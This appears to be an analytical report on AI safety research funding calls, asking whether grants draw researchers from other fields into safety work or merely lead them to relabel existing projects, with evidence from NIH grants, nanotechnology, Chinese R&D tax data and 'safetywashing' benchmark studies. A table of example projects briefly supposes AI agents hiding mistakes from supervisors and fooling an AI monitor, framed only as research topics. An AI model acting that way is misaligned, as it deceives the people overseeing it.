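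Myers's published abstract suggests that the scientists who pursue targeted grants may be productive enough to more than make up for the extra cost. According to the 2018 abstract, however, the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were quite similar.

There is also a theoretical case for paying scientists to change subject. The slides summarise a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which scientists divide their time between two technologies, only one of which has buyers today. Work on the other makes money only if demand changes and no rival has overtaken it by then. Society benefits whoever makes the improvement, so scientists spend less time on the second technology than would be best for society. Research on controlling AI systems that don't exist yet seems similar to work on the second technology. Myers points out that switching costs partly correct the problem,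 because some people remain stuck in an unfashionable field until it becomes useful.

### How long the change lasted

Accounts of Myers's work disagree about whether the winners stayed with their new subjects. Dinerstein (2019) summarised an early draft in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* and reported that many researchers returned to their main interests once the award ended. In the 2023 slides, Myers says that the changes of direction persist. The slides deserve more weight because they are later and Myers did the research. The analysis may have changed between the draft and publication.

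But "persist" may not mean that scientists stay on the new subject after their grants end. The appendix tracks winners' publications for five years after the funding decision. Grants in Myers's data averaged $1.9 million in total and $400,000 in the first year, which suggests they lasted nearly five years. A scientist still publishing on the new subject in year five may just be finishing the work the NIH paid for.

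AI safety grants are much shorter than the NIH's. The Alignment Project recommended projects of 6 to 24 months, so following its winners for five years from the start of their grants would cover at least three years after their funding ended. Its backers could therefore find out whether people stay much sooner than the NIH could.

Many people will need a second grant to stay, and funders may be less willing to renew support for someone who has changed subject. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) analysed renewals of more than 100,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2015. One of their four measures of risk was whether researchers had moved away from their earlier work. A large safety funder could run a smaller version of this analysis by checking whether newcomers and veterans with equally good first projects were equally likely to get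 more money.

### What happens to the work of people who move

Even people who want to change subject may do less influential work at first. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill and colleagues measured how far a new paper departed from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals cited in each. The greater the departure, the less impact the paper tended to have.

A newcomer's first safety paper may therefore disappoint a funder that judges by citations, even if the newcomer is very able. The penalty should be smaller for a project that stays close to the researcher's existing methods. Bei Jiang's work on rare AI failures, for example, applies the same statistical techniques to a new subject. Asking a statistician to start with an interpretability project would probably be a mistake.

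An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the paper, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the benefits of changing direction were under-explored. The reviewer also suggested other explanations for the pivot penalty, such as the timing of rewards. If papers in a new subject take longer to be noticed, early citation counts would overstate the penalty.

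The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields, which would be a particular problem in AI safety. A machine learning researcher who moves from image recognition to detecting deception in language models would hardly seem to have changed subject, because they may keep citing papers from the same conferences. But an economist who applies a familiar theorem to AI oversight, and cites machine learning papers to explain why, would seem to have moved a long way.

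*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found a penalty for changing discipline even among applicants to doctoral programmes. Scientists who change subject in mid-career give up contacts, expertise and a reputation, which could explain much of the penalty they face, but these applicants have little of any of these to lose. Those who were changing discipline had a harder time getting in. Those who enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to produce exceptionally influential work. This is evidence against the hope that a few brilliant outsiders will make up for the rest, although the study is about students, and established theorists such as Bergemann and Morris bring much more with them.

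In the same study, a recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the admissions penalty for changing discipline. The evidence is only suggestive, and people who can get such a letter may be better prepared in other ways. Still, safety funders could try letting outsiders name an established safety researcher to vouch for their first application.

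### A programme open to every discipline

The Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges Explorations programme tried to recruit outsiders on a large scale, inviting risky ideas on listed problems in global health and development. *Bold Ideas to Tackle Big Problems in Global Health and Development* (Buchsbaum and Neal, 2016) announced 43 winners from almost 1,400 applications in the 16th round. In the next round, the foundation chose 56 from more than 1,400. Neal, who worked on the programme, described it as open to "anyone from any discipline", from students to tenured professors.

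The programme was even more selective than the Alignment Project, with success rates of about 3 and 4 per cent in these two rounds, compared with 7.5 per cent. Selection also narrowed the geographical range in much the same way in the 16th round, when applications came from 99 countries but winners from only 12.

These totals don't show how many winners were new to global health or how many kept working on it. The foundation called these Phase I awards, and it could get an easy first measure of retention by counting how many newcomers later won funding for the same line of work.

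### From monkey vaccines to AI safety

Myers's estimates suggest that AI safety grants are too small to draw most scientists far from their current subjects. The average Alignment Project award was about $600,000 in total, for a project of up to two years. In Myers's example, the virologist wanted an extra $1 million a year just to work on a different virus.

Moving an economist into AI safety would probably take several such steps. If each step added $1 million a year, two steps would bring the virologist's price to $2.33 million a year. If each step multiplied the price by four, two steps would bring it to $5.3 million a year. Myers's data don't show which is right for large moves, because most of the scientists who applied to a call already worked on something close to its subject.

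But a call doesn't need to persuade the typical scientist to change subject. The Alignment Project had to fill only 60 places from many disciplines, so it could succeed by finding the few people who would find it unusually easy to switch. Some may be bored with their subject, and others may care enough about the risks from AI to switch without extra money. However, these people are also the most likely to have entered the field without the call.

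The obstacles to switching into AI safety also differ from those in medicine. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, while an AI safety theorist may need no equipment and an experimenter can use donated cloud credits. AI models can also write much of the code for an experiment, so an economist can more easily run one without years of training. Reputation may be the larger obstacle for outsiders. An economics department may give little credit for a paper at a machine learning conference, so a young economist who spends two years on such papers could lose a chance of tenure.

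Machine learning researchers have much less to give up. Someone who studies why image classifiers fail already has the technical skills to work on jailbreaks, and can publish the results at the same conferences. A modest grant could be enough to make this person switch, or to make them describe existing work in the funder's terms, which takes even less effort. They could also take a job at an AI company, or start working on safety because colleagues were doing so.

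Mathematicians usually work much further from AI safety, and few are likely to give up a tenured post, as Daniel Murfet did, for a one-year grant. A call might get more from them by asking for a single well-defined theorem, which they could prove without leaving their field. That would produce useful safety research, but the mathematicians wouldn't necessarily go on to work in safety.

Funding calls may do most to redirect researchers in fields moderately close to AI safety, such as statistics and theoretical computer science. Their work is close enough that a normal grant could matter, but they probably wouldn't have moved into AI safety on their own. This is a guess, but funders could test it by recording what applicants worked on before applying and what they were doing three years later.

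Money may also not be the main obstacle. Myers discusses earlier research which found that scientists from neighbouring fields moved into a field after prominent events such as the untimely death of a scientist, possibly because they faced less competition or fewer gatekeepers. If outsiders stay away from AI safety because they expect its established researchers to dismiss their ideas, a call that explicitly welcomes them could help even if the grants are small.

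### Why growth after a call proves little

Suppose 1,000 people published on AI safety in the year before a call and 1,500 did so two years later. If the call funded 60 projects and each brought in one new researcher, those researchers would account for only 12 per cent of the increase. The call may have influenced some people who didn't win, but most of the other newcomers probably came for different reasons.

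Many things besides funding calls can draw researchers into AI safety. Public concern about AI makes the subject more attractive, AI companies hire people to work on safety, and fellowships pay students to train in it. Several of these causes grew at the same time as the calls. Coefficient Giving more than doubled its spending on technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, the year of its large technical call and the launch of the Alignment Project. Anyone who entered the field in 2026 could have been responding to the calls, to other grants or to the news.

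Whatever caused the growth may also have caused the call. Myers gives the example of the Zika outbreak of 2016 and 2017, after which members of Congress asked for research on Zika and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call on dangerous pathogens. The outbreak would have interested virologists even if the NIH had done nothing, so the call can't be credited with every Zika paper that followed. The same problem arises when a government starts an AI safety call because voters are worried about AI.

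A partial solution is to compare topics that appeared in a call with topics that didn't. Myers did this for medical topics in NIH calls and found no sign that the NIH aimed its calls at "hot" topics. Someone could do the same for the 21 research areas in Open Philanthropy's 2025 call if the foundation published a list of the areas it considered but left out. If the included areas grew faster than the omitted ones after the call, but not before it, that would be fairly good evidence that the call had an effect. However, that growth would still include established safety researchers who moved from one safety topic to another.

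### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

A better test would follow applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one. Both groups wanted to do safety research, had similar scores and saw the same news and job advertisements. If many more of the winners are working on safety a few years later, the grant is probably the reason. Myers used a related method, based on how far each application was from the funding line, to estimate what NIH grants produced.

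The Alignment Project had 101 finalists and funded 60 of them. The AI Security Institute could rank the finalists by score and compare the ten just above the funding cutoff with the ten just below it. Two years after the grants end, it could check what all 20 people publish on, who employs them and who funds them. Suppose that seven of the ten winners are still working on safety, against four of the ten losers. This would suggest that the call kept three of the seven in the field, since the other four would probably have stayed without it.

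With groups this small, though, the difference could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a gap between 70 and 40 per cent takes about 42 people in each group. All the Alignment Project's finalists would barely be enough, and including them all would mean comparing the strongest winners with the weakest unsuccessful finalists. Looking only at newcomers would make the groups even smaller. Several funders would probably have to combine their records to get enough people.

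Unsuccessful applicants would also need careful tracking. Marginal Revolution's *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) reproduces the abstract of a study that compared early-career scientists just above and just below the NIH's funding line. A single near miss predicted a more than 10 per cent chance of disappearing from the NIH system permanently. Yet the near-miss scientists later published work with substantially more impact than that of the narrow winners, and the researchers thought the loss of weaker candidates did not fully explain the difference.

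Rejection may drive away a larger share of newcomers to AI safety than of young medical researchers, because a rejected newcomer has an established subject to go back to. To measure this, a funder should look for all the original applicants, including those now publishing on other subjects, such as auctions or particle physics. If it looked only at people who had applied for another safety grant, it would miss everyone who had left, and rejection would seem to have no effect on whether people stayed.

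The Alignment Project may also not have had a single cutoff score for funding, since its backers could use their own criteria and CIFAR's money went only to Canadian projects. A Canadian project might have won with a score that was too low to win elsewhere. That would complicate a simple ranking, but it could also provide a useful comparison. If a Canadian winner and a rejected applicant from another country had the same score, the difference in their results would have little to do with the quality of their proposals. In the slides, Myers describes how other economists used a similar feature of the NIH, which funds applications by their rank within a group, so an application's success can depend on the strength of its rivals.

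A funder starting a new call could avoid much of this difficulty by using a lottery for the close cases. Suppose reviewers have money for 60 projects, are sure about the best 40, and can't rank the next 40. Choosing 20 of those 40 at random would lower quality only slightly, since the reviewers had no strong reason to prefer any of them. It would give the funder 20 winners and 20 losers who differed only by chance, and after two or three rounds the funder would have enough people to detect a large effect.

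## Whether existing projects are relabelled to fit the listed areas

We can't tell whether grantees stay in AI safety without first separating safety projects from old projects that have been given a safety title. Sceptics suspect that funding calls produce many such relabelled projects. They have good reasons for this suspicion, but nearly all the hard evidence of relabelling comes from outside AI.

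### Why a new label is cheap

Changing what a lab studies is expensive. Myers estimated a high cost even for moving from one monkey virus to another. Rewriting an abstract takes an afternoon, so many applicants will do that instead if it would win them the same grant.

Broad calls make relabelling easier. In its 2025 technical call, Coefficient Giving expected to fund some research outside its 21 areas but gave priority to applications within them. It also acknowledged that the areas overlapped. Researchers whose work fell just outside an area therefore had a reason to describe it as just inside. The foundation warned that it might ask applicants to connect their proposals to its two main concerns, superintelligence and AI agents near human level. This warning helps newcomers see what matters to the foundation, but it also shows other applicants how to frame their existing work.

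The AI Security Institute was at least as flexible. When applicants asked whether the Alignment Project covered data privacy or the security of software and hardware, the Institute said it did if the work was linked to AI safety and security risks. Projects on vision models were eligible if they could show relevance to AI safety. A privacy researcher could probably explain such a link without changing any of the planned experiments.

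The usual definition of the field doesn't exclude much either. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines the view that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. According to the paper, many safety researchers would probably agree, although in practice they use a narrower definition. Under the broad definition, a lab that already tests image classifiers on distorted pictures to prevent accidents could accurately relabel that work as AI safety without changing it.

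Reviewers also see only the proposal, not the plan it replaced. The Alignment Project's timetable may have favoured existing plans. The Institute typically expected projects to begin within about two weeks of signing the agreement, though it made allowances for teams that had to recruit. Meeting that deadline is much easier for a team with a finished plan than for one that has just changed subject.

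Applicants can also learn to write for a funder. *The Way We Ask for Money* (Serrano Velarde, 2018) studies how scientists' justifications for funding changed over time. Applicants learn to write proposals by imitating other people's, working with experienced grant writers and going to workshops. A skilled writer can make one project appear to fit several different calls, though this needn't involve dishonesty.

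Reviewers catch clumsy attempts to relabel existing projects. The Cooperative AI Foundation found most of its 2024 proposals out of scope, and the manager of the corrigibility fund thought most applicants didn't understand the concept. But a lab that already studies jailbreaks fits a call on jailbreaks, so a reviewer would have no reason to suspect that its project is an old one.

### From new work to a new title

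Relabelling is a matter of degree. Suppose that the image lab had planned its tests before it read the call. It could respond in any of these ways:

| Degree of change | What the lab does with the grant |
| --- | --- |
| New work | Drops the image tests and studies whether AI agents hide mistakes from their supervisors |
| New question, familiar method | Uses its distortion techniques to see whether small changes in an agent's behaviour fool an AI monitor |
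| Real extension | Runs the planned tests, then adds an experiment on predicting failures before a system goes into use |
| New framing | Runs only the planned tests, and adds a discussion of what they mean for advanced AI |
| Changed title | Runs only the planned tests, and changes the title and a sentence of the introduction |

Most people would call the top two rows redirection and the bottom two relabelling. The real extension is harder to classify, because the added experiment could take a week or most of the grant. A sensible measure seems to be the share of the budget that pays for work that wasn't in the old plan. If the extra experiment costs £20,000 of a £450,000 budget, the project is mostly relabelled.

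A few relabelled projects can make a call seem to bring more new work into AI safety than it does. Suppose a funder makes 60 awards, as the Alignment Project did, with this invented split: 20 continue known safety work, 25 are redirected and 15 are relabelled. 40 projects would seem new to AI safety from their titles, but the field would have gained only 25, so counting by title would overstate the gain by 60 per cent (15 ÷ 25).

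Relabelling also makes the cost of each project gained look lower than it is. If the call cost £27 million, the funder would appear to have paid £675,000 per project gained, but the real figure would be £1.08 million.

The result also depends on how people classify extensions. If a more generous reader moved five of the 15 relabelled projects into the redirected group, the real gain would be 30 and the overstatement would fall to 33 per cent. Two honest analysts reading the same 60 proposals could therefore give estimates of the overstatement that differ by nearly a factor of two.

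### Physicists and the nanotechnology label

Researchers have studied how scientists respond to funders for decades, mostly by asking the scientists. For *The art of getting funded* (2006), Grit Laudel interviewed 45 experimental physicists at universities in Germany and 21 in Australia, and compared the conditions under which they got money with what they did to get it. The physicists had strategies for choosing funders and for adapting their research to them, which differed between the two countries and between top scientists and the rest.

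The physicists' adaptation affected the content of their research, including its quality and how innovative it was. This is at least as much evidence for redirection as for relabelling, because changing only the titles would have left the content the same. However, redirection isn't always an improvement, and a safety funder could move good researchers into duller work than they would have chosen.

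In a later review, *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, Laudel (2023) sorted these responses into four kinds: changing the funding environment, strategies for acquiring resources, strategies for using them, and adapting the content of research. Relabelling fits most naturally under acquiring resources. But Laudel argues that all four kinds affect the content of research, so a scientist who sets out only to win money may end up doing different research.

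*Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain* compared two groups of Danish biomedical researchers at the same university. One group worked in privately funded centres and had benefited from the funding, while the other worked in an ordinary department and had lost out. The researchers felt considerable pressure to adapt their work as competition grew and money became concentrated on fewer specialties.

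Interviews can reveal motives that award lists don't show, but they can't establish how common relabelling is, because people may not admit to it or may sincerely believe that their project changed. The physics findings should apply better to AI researchers who need a lot of computing power than to theorists, because a physicist without a grant may be unable to run an experiment, while an economist with a salary can ignore a call that doesn't suit them.

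Nanotechnology is a closer parallel to AI safety, because it was a new field with a fashionable name and a lot of money. In *Field Expansion and Contraction*, Grodal (2018) followed five communities in the field from the early 1980s to 2005. Grodal distinguished the field's symbolic boundary, roughly what the label meant, from its social boundary, or who belonged. The core communities, futurists and government officials, at first widened both boundaries to bring the field more money and cultural resources.

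According to Grodal, a field's core groups wanted its label to match its membership. Groups at the edge that identified only weakly with the field pursued their own interests, whether or not the label matched the membership. If AI safety works the same way, funders may themselves have encouraged relabelling by describing the field broadly enough to attract more people. Those who care least about the field would then be the most likely to apply the label loosely.

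*Hedging Your Bets* (Granqvist, Grodal and Woolley) found that some executives claimed the nanotechnology label for their firms while others disowned it or hedged, and that the firms' technical abilities alone didn't explain the choice. A machine learning professor might hedge too, by calling a project "AI safety" in a grant application and "robustness" in a conference paper, because the funder and the conference reward different terms.

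These studies make relabelling in AI safety quite plausible, but they don't show how often it happens. Nanotechnology firms were also selling products and courting investors, so they had reasons for relabelling that an academic applying for a grant doesn't have.

### How much research Chinese firms relabelled

The best measurement of relabelling comes from tax records. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied InnoCom, a programme that cut the income tax rate for firms that spent enough of their revenue on research and development (R&D). From 2008, qualifying firms paid 15 per cent instead of 25 per cent. To qualify, large firms had to spend 3 per cent of sales on R&D, medium firms 4 per cent and small firms 6 per cent.

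The economists first counted how many firms reported each level of R&D and found that the tax break was clearly changing what firms reported. Firms clustered just above the threshold for their own size and not at the thresholds for other sizes. Without the tax break, the counts should change smoothly from one level to the next. Large foreign-owned firms, which already paid low taxes before 2008, started clustering only after a reform ended that advantage.

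To see how much of the change was real, the economists used the fact that Chinese firms report R&D as part of their administrative expenses, which also include costs such as office equipment and business travel. A firm can therefore inflate its R&D by relabelling an office bill as R&D, but its other administrative expenses will then fall by the same amount.

They did fall just where firms reached the threshold. For large firms, the drop was 0.8 per cent of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. Chen and colleagues then built a model in which firms choose between doing more research and relabelling other costs, and adjusted it until 30,000 simulated firms behaved like the large firms in the data.

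They estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2 per cent of reported R&D on average, ranging from 4.3 per cent for a firm at the 10th percentile to 42.3 per cent at the 90th. But real research also rose, by 16.4 per cent at the median firm that responded to the programme.

Even when relabelling makes up a modest share of reported R&D, it can account for a large share of the increase. For example, a firm might report 100 units of R&D, of which 24 are relabelled and 76 are real. If the tax break raised its real R&D by 16.4 per cent, the firm would have done about 65 units without it. Reported R&D would then have risen by 35 units, but real R&D by only 11. This calculation is rough because it combines an average with a median. In an earlier draft of the paper, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) attributed only 30 per cent of the increase in reported R&D to relabelling.

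Some of the drop in other expenses could also have a legitimate explanation. Firms may have moved money from administration into research, or started counting research they had overlooked. When the economists assumed that a quarter of the drop was real, their other results hardly changed.

The 24 per cent figure for Chinese firms cannot be assumed to hold for AI safety funding, because those firms received a large tax cut for crossing an exact threshold, while a grant applicant has to persuade reviewers. Relabelling is also harder to detect in grants. Tax records show both the category that grew and the one that shrank, but a list of funded projects shows only the new safety work, not what the researchers stopped doing.

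The incentives may apply to AI safety funding better than the number does. Firms found it easy to exaggerate their R&D slightly but hard to exaggerate it a lot, so a safety funder should probably expect more exaggerated projects than entirely fake ones. In the simulations, a larger tax cut increased both real research and the share of R&D that was relabelled. Larger safety grants might do the same.

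The programme's list of favoured industries was too broad and vague to be a real obstacle, much like a call that accepts anything linked to AI risk. Focusing audits on the firms that applied for the reduced rate made relabelling harder. This is encouraging for safety funders, because a funder with 60 grantees can examine each one far more closely than a tax office can examine every firm in a country.

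### Safety labels on benchmarks

AI researchers have studied a related problem, safetywashing, which means presenting ordinary improvements in AI as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether more capable models also score higher on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models.

They began by giving each model a single capabilities score, based on 12 benchmarks of things like knowledge, mathematics and reasoning:

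capabilities score = the sum, over all 12 benchmarks, of (weight of the benchmark × the model's standardised result)

The researchers used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to choose the weights that best separated the models. For the 26 chat models, the resulting capabilities score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in results. The researchers then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, and minus 100 per cent means the reverse. They treated any correlation below 40 per cent as low.

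Scores on about half the safety benchmarks largely tracked the models' capability. The correlation was 82 per cent for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral norms, and 81 per cent for TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. But more capable models did somewhat worse on tests of resisting jailbreaks, and considerably worse on tests of whether they just tell users what they want to hear.

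Funders favour scalable oversight, which researchers often test on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. GPQA scores had a 78 per cent correlation with models' general capabilities, and Ren and colleagues concluded that many scalable oversight methods tend to be repackaged ways of improving models generally. That amounts to accusing an established safety subfield, rather than newcomers, of relabelling. But the correlation shows only that GPQA can't separate better oversight from a better model. A method could still help people supervise AI even if researchers chose a poor test for it.

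Later studies found further problems with safety labels. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks with the same safety label often ranked the models quite differently. The researchers also calculated what they called a relabelling statistic for benchmarks they suspected of having the wrong label:

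relabelling statistic = average strength of correlation with benchmarks under the suggested label − average strength of correlation with benchmarks under the current label

Accuracy on BBQ, which is supposed to measure bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, which suggests that "reasoning" is the better label for it.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. In one of them, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. The link between R-Judge scores and capability depended on the scoring method. The scores' correlation with a general knowledge test was 0.71 when safe and unsafe records had equal weight, but only 0.16 when only the safe records counted. On R-Judge's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe"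 would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) still cites the original finding as a weakness of fixed safety tests. The finding should concern grantmakers because an applicant could promise to raise a safety score that would rise anyway with the next, larger model.

However, all these studies concern labels on benchmarks, so they can't show how many grant applicants relabel their work. A researcher can choose a bad benchmark for a new project, or relabel an old project that uses a good one.

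### Suspicion and direct evidence

Ren and colleagues briefly name the pursuit of grants as one of three sources of safetywashing. In their account, someone whose results mainly make AI more capable has a reason to present them to funders as safety work. They work in the field and may well have seen this happen, but they give no cases or figures, so the remark is a suspicion about incentives.

Another of their sources is safety by association, where people tend to accept work from a safety team or a famous safety researcher as safety work, even if they would see it as ordinary AI research under other names. If so, insiders may find relabelling easiest, and a count of newcomers alone will miss them. The remaining source is public relations by AI companies, which has little to do with grants.

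Direct evidence of relabelling would be a grantee's admission, or a plan from before the call that matched the funded project. Funders have the proposals, but normally only the applicant has the earlier plan. Testimony from funders can also be evidence against relabelling. For example, a colleague of Jake Mendel credited him with bringing many grantees into AI safety.

### What funders ask about earlier plans

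The AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund has the clearest safeguard against relabelling, because it asks for research that wouldn't happen without its money. This at least makes applicants consider whether their project would go ahead anyway, and anyone who lies about it has made a false statement to a government funder. But a lab could honestly meet this condition with an old project it had no money to carry out.

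The Alignment Project's five criteria don't include a test for relabelled projects. Applicants had to explain why their organisation needed the money and declare any funding from other sources. These declarations could reveal that another funder was already paying for the same work, but not that the organisation had planned to run the project on its ordinary budget.

The AI Security Institute also let applicants it had rejected from its two earlier schemes reuse their applications for the Alignment Project. It said that anyone rejected this time could revise their proposal for a later round, but that initial checks would reject an exact copy. An applicant can satisfy this rule by rewording the proposal without changing the research.

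A reused application is strong evidence that the new call didn't inspire the project. But it's also fairly good evidence that the project needs money, since the researcher has already asked for funding and still hasn't done the work. So a funder that wants additional research has little reason to ban reuse, though it should count these projects separately if it wants to report how many people it redirected.

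Monitoring after the award doesn't help much in detecting relabelled projects. The Alignment Project pays its grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on milestones, and they typically have monthly calls with a sponsor. These checks show whether a team is doing what it promised. A team that relabelled an old project should find its milestones especially easy to meet, because it may have already done much of the work.

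Funders could ask applicants what work they will stop or postpone if they get the grant. An economist who is changing direction, for example, should be able to name a paper on auctions that they will postpone. If the applicant won't postpone anything and the lab isn't hiring anyone, the funder should ask whether the project was already under way.

### How an outsider could check

Someone without access to the proposals can still compare a funded project with what the grantee did before:

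1. Collect the grantee's papers and preprints (papers that researchers post online before a journal accepts them) from the two or three years before the call. For the Alignment Project, the important dates are 30 July 2025, when the call opened, and 20 February 2026, when the government announced the awards. A preprint from June 2025 with the same question and method would show that the project came first. One from March 2026 would suggest that the team had done most of the work before the money arrived.
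2. Look for other funders in the acknowledgements of those papers and in public grant databases. If a national science agency had already paid for the same experiments, the safety grant probably added little, unless it made them larger.
3. Compare the question, the method and the data separately. A statistician who applies a familiar method to a new question about AI has changed direction, but one who only describes the old question in new terms has not.
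4. Read the papers that come out of the grant. If they never mention the safety problem in the award announcement, the label may have been for the funder's benefit.

A check for relabelling should compare experiments as well as wording. A measure like Myers's, which compares the topics in two texts, could count a change of vocabulary as a change of subject. A lab that replaced "distorted pictures" with "unexpected inputs to advanced AI" would appear to have changed subject substantially, even if its experiments were the same.

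A match with earlier work isn't enough to show that a project has been relabelled. For example, a quick search would connect Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's project to older papers, because Silverstein had helped develop their optimiser before the award. But the larger tests and the work on misaligned solutions look like a real extension.

This kind of check will miss some relabelled projects, because most plans never appear in public, and will wrongly flag some others, because most researchers reuse their methods. Suppose it flags 12 of the 15 relabelled projects in the invented call, but also 5 of the 25 redirected ones. The total of 17 would be close to the true 15, but nearly a third of the flagged projects would not be relabelled. An outsider should therefore publish an estimate for the whole call, and ask grantees for their side before naming anyone.

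### When relabelled work is worth funding

Supporters can reply that a new label sometimes comes before a real change. Suppose the image lab wins a grant for tests it had already planned. Over the next year, the lab's leader talks to a safety researcher every month, meets other grantees and hires a student who applied because the job advertisement mentioned "AI safety". The leader may then choose a different second project than they would have without the grant. In that case the grant would have redirected the lab, even though any check would classify the first project as relabelled.

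This is plausible, and it has some support from Laudel's argument that strategies for getting money also affect the content of research. But Grodal's work suggests a less hopeful outcome, in which people who identify only weakly with a field may use its label while it benefits them and then drop it.

Relabelled work can also be good. If a lab is already developing a promising way to detect deception in AI models, a grant that lets it finish in one year instead of three could be very valuable, especially if powerful AI arrives soon. The lab's leader wouldn't have changed direction, and the funder shouldn't want them to. Many of the Chinese firms that relabelled some of their spending also did more real research.

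The value of that speed depends on the project. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that will persist as models get larger. Finishing early matters much less if the next generation of models would have solved the problem anyway, and the work could do harm if it mainly makes AI more capable. The work on deception could easily meet this standard, but the image lab's tests might not.

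If a funder only wants useful results, it can judge the research on its merits, and it matters little whether the lab planned the work before the call. A funder that has promised to bring new people into AI safety should look at what grantees choose to work on after the grant, when they no longer need to match their wording to a call.
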